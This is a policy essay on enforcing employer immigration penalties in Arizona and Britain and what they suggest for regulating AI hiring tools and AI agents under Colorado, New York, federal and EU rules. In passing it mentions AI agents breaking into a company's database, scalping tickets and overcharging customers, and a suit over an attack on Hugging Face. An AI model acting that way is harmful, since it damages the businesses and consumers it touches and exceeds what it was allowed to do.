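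The dispute has since moved to the rules the attorney general is writing. He has told businesses that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding. The Chamber wants another 12 months before the duties begin, or else a leniency policy written into the rules. It also wants a narrower test of when software "materially influences" a decision. If it gets one, employers in Colorado could have almost as much room to exempt themselves as employers in New York.

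Three consumer groups, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asked for stronger rules at the same stage, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing.

### Washington and Brussels

A federal law could also override state rules for deployers. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Colorado's became an early target.

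Congress tried again on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, it would require the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

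Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the ban as covering state laws "targeting the development of AI models". An employer that uses a hiring tool is not developing a model, so Local Law 144 would probably survive the ban. Colorado's duties on deployers might also survive, but its requirement that developers document their tools is less likely to.

A Senate draft could go further. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms, federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. Congress does not appear to have passed either draft. Bullis (2026) pointed out in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that the drafts compete with dozens of other AI bills.

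The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter duties. It requires deployers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to put trained people in charge of them, keep their logs for at least six months and inform workers before using them. Firms that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide sales, whichever is higher for a large company. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for hiring and similar uses until as late as December 2027, and the EU later postponed them.

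The Commission had a reasonable case for delay, since the technical standards firms needed to comply were late. But a delay also gives opponents more time to weaken a rule, as Colorado's legislators did. Politicians stepped in for onion growers only after a raid, whereas firms facing a new AI rule can get relief before a regulator has caught anyone.

### Who gains, who is hurt and who can complain

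The politics of hiring software resemble those of unauthorized hiring in that the gains are obvious and the losses are hard to see. If Cholla gets 2,000 applications and a person would need three minutes to read each, the software saves it 100 hours of work. Employers also know exactly what an audit costs. But suppose the software lowers an older applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 8%. Over 100 applications to employers using similar software, that person would get about eight interviews instead of ten. Luck alone commonly moves the number by three in either direction, so the applicant could not tell that the software had made a difference.

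But the people who lose here are rejected job applicants, who number in the millions and can safely vote and complain. Unauthorized workers could not vote and risked deportation if they complained. New York employers also did not need to pressure anyone to stop enforcement, as the onion growers did, because the agency had few staff for the job and received hardly any complaints. Those problems are easier to fix than political pressure. Colorado looks much more like Georgia and Nebraska, with businesses asking for relief and a governor willing to give it.

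Fans who miss a concert because a reseller's AI agent bought the tickets seldom know why. A company whose database an agent breaks into knows that something has happened, and it has lawyers. A regulator that relies on complaints will therefore probably hear about break-ins and lost deposits but learn little about scalping, hidden advertising or small overcharges.

### Whether public alarm changes this

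One could object that 2026 is a bad year to predict weak enforcement of AI rules. California is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and its regulators are paying closer attention to AI hiring tools after reports of racial bias (PYMNTS, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the suit against Workday, while the city of New York has received two complaints. In October, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, told New York's city council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path (The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*).

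This is a serious objection, and the 1986 law never had support from people who feared human extinction. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote also suggests that few politicians want to be seen protecting AI companies from the states.

Still, most of this alarm concerns the companies that build the most powerful models. It may lead to strict rules for OpenAI and Anthropic but do little about an airline that never checks an agent's registration. The Senate draft could create new federal powers over developers while ending state rules for deployers. Demand for a crackdown can also fade quickly, as it did in Nebraska.

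Private suits are a more reliable answer because they don't need a willing regulator. They are slow, though, and the Workday case is still undecided after almost four years. They also tend to need a victim who knows about the harm and has lost enough to interest a lawyer. A fixed payment for each violation would help when losses are small, since 5,000 overcharged customers could bring one case without proving what each had lost. It would also attract lawsuits over trivial errors, so a law would have to limit the payment to serious violations, such as running an agent without registering it.

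Neither version of Colorado's law gives individuals a right to sue. Only one elected official can enforce it, and that official has already promised to do so leniently.

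## Tougher employer penalties in Arizona and Britain

Supporters of employer penalties say the 1986 law failed because the federal government never seriously applied it. Critics reply that no version would work. Arizona and Britain offer a partial test, since both went further than the federal government. Arizona made E-Verify compulsory in 2008 and threatened to close businesses that repeatedly hired unauthorized workers. Britain can fine employers without proving they knew a worker was unauthorized.

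### Arizona's license penalty

The Legal Arizona Workers Act passed by large margins in 2007, while employers faced the threat of a ballot initiative with harsher penalties, according to the law firm Littler. It required every employer to run new hires through E-Verify from January 1, 2008. The law imposed no fines, but an employer that knowingly or intentionally employed an unauthorized worker could lose its business license, temporarily for a first violation and permanently for a second.

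According to Yavapai County's *Legal Arizona Workers Act FAQ*, complaints go to the state's attorney general or the county attorney, and the county attorney can sue to suspend or revoke a firm's license. "License" covers almost any permit, registration or charter needed to operate. This penalty, like deregistration for an AI company, costs a firm more the more its business is worth.

The US Chamber of Commerce and civil rights groups challenged the law. The 1986 Act bars states from punishing employers over unauthorized workers "other than through licensing and similar laws", and the two sides disagreed about the scope of that exception. In May 2011 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting*, that Arizona's penalties fell within the exception. Justice Stephen Breyer objected that Arizona had raised the penalty for hiring an unauthorized worker but not the penalty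 for turning away a legal one, which he said would lead cautious employers to discriminate.

Arizona required employers to use E-Verify, but the majority also noted that an employer that ignored the requirement lost only the legal presumption that it had hired lawfully.

### Three employers in 18 years

An Associated Press review (2013) found that officials had taken only three of Arizona's 147,000 employers to civil court over illegal hiring. The first to be penalized was a Phoenix sandwich shop, which agreed to close for two days and accept three years' probation, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Arizona Issues LAWA Sanctions* (2010). The Arizona Attorney General's *Court Orders* lists two concluded cases, against a sandwich shop and a company called Waterworld. Most other counts give three, and the Migration Policy Institute still gave three in late 2025.

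A lack of money did not limit enforcement in Arizona at first. Legislators had set aside about $5 million for it, and at least $1.44 million was unspent two years later, according to *Arizona Punishes Zero Illegal Alien Employers*, by the conservative advocacy group Judicial Watch. County attorneys have since stopped taking complaints, Phenomenal World reports.

With three penalties in 18 years, an average Arizona employer's chance of being penalized is about 1 in 880,000 a year. The chance of a federal fine for an average establishment is higher, at about 1 in 39,000. Arizona also kept the knowledge standard on which many federal cases had failed. The admission by the kitchen manager at Zipps, the Phoenix restaurant chain, followed a federal raid.

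### Comparing Arizona with a synthetic Arizona

The law nevertheless seems to have had a large effect. The economists Bohn, Lofstrom and Raphael, in *Did the 2007 Legal Arizona Workers Act Reduce the State's Unauthorized Immigrant Population?*, estimated it in four steps:

1. They used a large monthly government survey to measure the share of each state's residents who were Hispanic and not citizens. The survey does not ask about legal status, but most people in this group in Arizona were unauthorized.

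2. They built a "synthetic Arizona", a weighted average of other states that tracked Arizona closely from 1998 to 2006. For this group it was about 75% California, with the rest from North Carolina and Maryland. They left out four states with similar laws.

3. They compared the real and synthetic Arizonas in 2008 and 2009. The share of noncitizen Hispanics fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to the synthetic state, from a starting level of about 10%.

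4. They repeated the exercise for 46 other states, as if each had passed the same law at the same time. Arizona's drop was the largest of the 47, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

The drop was 1.8 percentage points when measured across all immigrants, so the law removed or kept away between 93,000 and 112,000 people in a state of 6.2 million.

Bohn and colleagues argue that the recession, which destroyed construction jobs just as the law began, does not explain the decline in Arizona's immigrant population, because employment and construction fell about as much in neighboring areas. Rental vacancies also rose sharply while vacancies in owner-occupied homes did not, which is more consistent with immigrants moving out than with frightened immigrants staying but no longer answering government surveys. The share of naturalized Hispanic citizens, whom the law did not target,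 showed no comparable fall.

### Why a law that was hardly used had an effect

Bohn and colleagues attribute the effect to deterrence. The number of Arizona employers enrolled in E-Verify rose from under 300 in March 2007 to over 38,000 in January 2010, and employers used it to check about half of all new hires in the year ending September 2009. Many firms evidently enrolled because the law required it.

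The checks probably do not explain the whole drop. If E-Verify caught about 46% of unauthorized workers, and employers checked half of all hires, it would have stopped fewer than a quarter of unauthorized applicants. Those it stopped could apply to firms that did not check.

Fear of the penalty may account for more. Suppose Saguaro Linen, an invented Phoenix laundry, is worth $500,000 and saves $5,000 a year by employing an unauthorized worker. In January 2008 its owner might have guessed a 1 in 100 chance of losing the license. The expected loss would then be $5,000, enough to cancel the gain. But if a tenth of Arizona's employers hired unauthorized workers, the real chance of any penalty was about 1 in 88,000. Even if every penalty had closed a business for good, the expected loss would have been about $6.

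Workers made similar guesses, and some had more reason to be afraid than their employers did. Joe Arpaio, the sheriff of Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, used state identity-theft laws to raid workplaces and arrest the staff. So the estimated effect of the employer law probably includes some people who left because of the sheriff.

If employers comply because they overestimate the risk of punishment, the law's effect should fade as they learn the real odds. The evidence is mixed. The Dallas Fed's *Digital Enforcement* (2017) used a similar method and found that Arizona's likely unauthorized population fell for five years and then began to grow. But in 2015 it was still 17% lower than in 2008, and 28% lower than the projection without the law. A rule for AI agents might also get good early compliance from firms that do not yet know how seldom the regulator acts. Arizona's experience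 suggests that this could last several years, giving the regulator time to build a working inspection program.

### Other states

The Dallas Fed study covered seven states that required all or nearly all employers to use E-Verify. The table shows the study's 2015 results for six of those states alongside their enforcement records, most of which come from Phenomenal World.

| State | Likely unauthorized residents, against projection | Likely unauthorized workers, against projection | Enforcement by the state |
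|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 28% below | 33% below | Three employers penalized |
| Mississippi | 70% below | 83% below | No serious monitoring |
| Utah | 30% below | 34% below | The law names no penalty |
| Georgia | No measurable change | 14% below | Nine firms audited, no penalties |
| North Carolina | No measurable change | No measurable change | 52 firms audited, no penalties |
| South Carolina | No measurable change | No measurable change | 30,173 firms investigated |

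South Carolina has investigated about a quarter of its businesses, so it should have the largest effect if enforcement explained the results, but the study detected no effect there. However, the state cut its audit staff from 22 to three in 2011 and switched to paper audits that relied heavily on employers' own reports. A 2017 investigation found that no firm on probation for E-Verify violations had lost its license.

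The largest estimates are the least reliable. Only about 30,000 working-age people in Mississippi were in the likely unauthorized group, and the model projected that the number working would more than double in seven years without the law. The estimate for Alabama, the study's seventh state, has the same problem. The model projected that the number of likely unauthorized workers there would grow by 137% in three years, but it grew by 3%, which left it 57% below the projection. Arizona's estimate deserves more weight because it is based on about 350,000 people.

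### Workers who moved to smaller firms or worked for themselves

Some of those who stayed in Arizona changed how they worked. According to the same economists' later paper, *Do E-Verify Mandates Improve Labor Market Outcomes* (2015), the share of likely unauthorized men in formal jobs fell by about 11 percentage points, and their self-employment rate doubled. Because the law exempted independent contractors, a laundry could stop employing a driver and pay the same man as a self-employed contractor without checking his work authorization.

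Ayromloo, Feigenberg and Lubotsky (2020), in *States Taking the Reins*, found that employment at smaller firms was another way around E-Verify mandates. They used government records of E-Verify use by firm size to compare states with and without mandates. In the first full year after a state passed a mandate, the ratio of checks to new hires rose by 23 percentage points at firms with 20 or more employees, but only three points at smaller firms. Nearly all of the fall in Hispanic employment came from the larger firms, and some workers moved to smaller ones.

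The researchers found no sign that unauthorized immigrants left the states that passed mandates. This differs from the Arizona result partly because they measured from the date a law passed. The unauthorized population tended to rise between a law's passage and the date it took effect, so measuring from the later date makes any fall look bigger. They also suggest that Arizona was unusual because it passed several hostile laws in those years. The study does not overturn the Arizona result, since it did find a fall when measuring from the date a law took effect, but it is a good reason not to expect Arizona's population loss elsewhere.

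Mandates can also make workers more dependent on their employers. Because E-Verify applies only to new hires, an unauthorized worker who already has a job is safer staying in it, even if the pay is poor. Ayromloo and colleagues found that Hispanic workers left jobs about 13% less often after a mandate passed. Orrenius and Zavodny, in *How do e-verify mandates affect unauthorized immigrant workers*, found that hourly earnings fell among likely unauthorized Mexican men, while employment rose among likely unauthorized Mexican women.

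In 2024, the Arizona House passed a resolution to close the contractor gap. It would have required firms to check the work eligibility of independent contractors and subcontractors, with felony charges and fines of $10,000 per worker, according to Reason's *Arizona Is Weighing Nonsensical New E-Verify Measures*. After businesses objected, the state Senate replaced the proposal. The version voters approved that November instead made it a felony for workers to give an employer false documents to get past E-Verify.

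Ohio has gone further in one industry. A law that took effect in March 2026 requires contractors, subcontractors and labor brokers in nonresidential construction to use E-Verify (Harris 2026, *H.B. 246 Final Analysis*).

Operators could evade AI agent registration in the same two ways. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act applies to agents that use the largest platforms, so unregistered agents could move to smaller sites. And if a law covered companies but exempted individuals, a company could pay people to run agents under their own names.

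### Britain's fines without proof of knowledge

A British law of 1996 made it a crime to employ someone without permission to work, but it led to few convictions. Since 2008 the Home Office, the interior ministry, has been able to fine employers directly and does not have to show what they knew. The employer avoids the fine if it made a prescribed check before the job began, which officials call a "statutory excuse". Knowingly employing such a worker remains a crime, and the check does not protect an employer that knew. The check works roughly like this:

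1. A British or Irish applicant shows a passport or another listed document, either to the employer or through a certified identity-checking company.

2. Most other applicants give the employer a code. It opens a Home Office web page with the applicant's photograph and any limits on the work they may do.

3. The employer makes sure that the photograph matches the applicant, and keeps a dated copy until two years after the job ends.

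4. If the permission to work is temporary, the employer checks again before it expires.

For foreign applicants, the British check is better than E-Verify because it shows the employer a photograph of the identity's real owner. But an impostor can claim to be British and show the passport of someone who looks similar. An employer who accepts a false document is liable only if it is reasonably apparent that the document is false, so a good forgery protects British employers much as it protected American employers under Form I-9.

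Britain's maximum fine per worker was £10,000 in 2008 and £20,000 from 2014. In February 2024 the government raised it to £45,000 for a first breach and £60,000 for a repeat. When it announced the increase in August 2023, the government said it had issued almost 5,000 penalties, worth £88.4 million, since the start of 2018. That is nearly 900 a year, or about one for every 1,600 of the country's 1.4 million employers. In the first three months of 2025 it issued 748, the most in any quarter since 2016.

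At that rate, an employer risks much more than in the United States. If a tenth of British employers (140,000) hired unauthorized workers and received all the penalties, about 1 in 47 of them would be fined each year. At £45,000 per fine, the expected fine would be about £960 a year. An employer that saved £1 an hour on one full-time worker would gain about £1,900 a year, so the expected fine would cancel about half of the gain. The same calculation for the United States gave an expected fine of $19 against a gain of $2,080. But a British employer that paid half the minimum wage would still save far more than the expected fine.

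Employers also pay less than the Home Office demands. A first offender gets 30% off for paying quickly, employers can object or appeal, and some companies close before paying. The Insolvency Service, the agency that deals with failed companies, regularly bans directors whose restaurants or takeaways went into liquidation with these fines unpaid. A ban stops them from running another company for some years but does not recover the money. Tripling the maximum fine may therefore have little effect on the small firms least able to pay it.

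### Illegal working and discrimination in Britain

Nobody has shown that Britain's fines reduced illegal working. Britain has no equivalent of the Arizona study because the rules apply nationwide, leaving no similar region for comparison. In 2020 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the Home Office did not know what the roughly £400 million a year it spent on immigration enforcement achieved. The rise in fines since 2024 reflects more raids and could have happened whether illegal working was growing or shrinking.

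The evidence of harm to legal residents is stronger. The people affected by the Windrush scandal of 2018 had come lawfully from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries, many as children, and had never needed papers. Some lost their jobs because they could not produce the documents on the list. Their employers had little reason to take their word, because the excuse depends on a document and not on whether the worker is entitled to work. An employer that kept such a worker risked a fine if it was wrong, and dismissing the worker cost much less.

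The evidence that British employers avoid foreign-looking applicants is thinner than GAO's for the United States. The closest finding concerns landlords, who face fines under a similar scheme if they do not check tenants' immigration status. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that some landlords discriminated because of the scheme, but ruled the scheme lawful.

### Delivery riders and rented accounts

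The British fines originally applied only to firms that employed people under a contract of employment. Food delivery companies such as Deliveroo treated their riders as self-employed and let them send a substitute, so a rider with permission to work could rent his account to someone without it. In 2023 the Supreme Court relied partly on that right when it ruled that Deliveroo's riders were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of union rights. Letting riders send substitutes therefore helped the company avoid both labor law and the immigration fines.

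In a Home Office operation in April 2023, two in five of the riders officers stopped were working illegally. Officers may have chosen whom to stop, so the figure is a poor guide to all riders, but it suggests the gap was large. The companies later added checks that compare a rider's face with the account holder's photograph.

Parliament legislated to close the gap with the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025, which became law on December 2. It extends the fines to firms that engage casual workers and individual subcontractors, and to online services that match people with paid work. The Act left the start date to ministers, who consulted on the details until December 10, 2025. The Act goes further than the EU's rule on subcontractors, because a platform can be liable even if it only introduces the worker to the customer.

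A rented rider account resembles Perplexity's use of a customer's Amazon login, since in both cases the company sees a valid user on a real account. The delivery companies could ask for a photograph of the person on the bicycle. Amazon can also ask its customer for a photograph, but it would show only that the customer was at the keyboard when it was taken.

### Whether anyone has really tried employer penalties

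Advocates of compulsory E-Verify conclude that the country needs a national mandate backed by inspections. In *E-Verify Continues To Be Employers' Best Tool to Verify Employees' Work Authorization* (Center for Immigration Studies), Jacobs (2023) proposes using Social Security and tax records to find likely offenders, and letting employers accept licenses only from states that share their records. In *Ensuring a Legal Workforce in Arizona*, the America First Policy Institute expects wages to rise in some jobs.

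The Arizona evidence partly supports this. Bohn and colleagues found that, among white men with little education, those with jobs earned more after the law, but fewer had jobs. They found no overall gain for legal low-skilled workers.

Jenkins gives newer figures in *U.S.-Born Men Are Returning to the Labor Force*, written for NumbersUSA, which campaigns for lower immigration. Between January 2025 and February 2026, employment rose by 412,000 among native-born workers and fell by 606,000 among immigrants. Jenkins credits immigration enforcement and wants a mandate to make the gains last. But these changes happened without a national mandate, so they are not evidence that one would work. The totals alone are also not enough to separate the effect of enforcement from other causes.

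Libertarians object to the check even if it works. Reason's *E-Verify Makes Working for a Living a Privilege Granted by the Government* cites the American Civil Liberties Union's warning that every worker would need the government's permission to earn a living. It also cites an estimate that the system's errors could improperly deny work to about 400,000 people. The estimate applies a rate of 1 in 400 to the whole workforce, but that rate counts workers who successfully challenged a mismatch, so it includes people who faced a delay along with any who lost a job. The objection to needing permission does not depend on the estimate. Britain has accepted this kind of permission, since every new employee there must show proof of the right to work.

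Workers' advocates think the penalties fall on the wrong people. Phenomenal World argues that state mandates push unauthorized workers off the books, where employers have more power over them, and calls for giving them legal status instead. In *E‑Verify*, a paper for the American Immigration Council, McConnell, Dellon and colleagues (2026) conclude that E‑Verify has not proven effective at preventing unauthorized employment. They also report employers' warnings that mandates worsen labor shortages. Both claims can be partly true, but if mandates cause shortages, they must be keeping some people from working.

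The claim that employer penalties were never seriously tried is right about Arizona, where officials penalized three firms, and mostly right about the US federal government. It is weaker for Britain, which dropped the need to prove that the employer knew and fines employers far more often. Britain has shown that a government can impose such fines in large numbers, but not that they reduce illegal working. Arizona is evidence against the claim that no version can work, because its law probably led tens of thousands of people to leave or stay away even though officials barely used it. Yet many of those who stayed moved into jobs that the law did not cover, and heavier fines on the employers it did cover would have given workers more reason to move.
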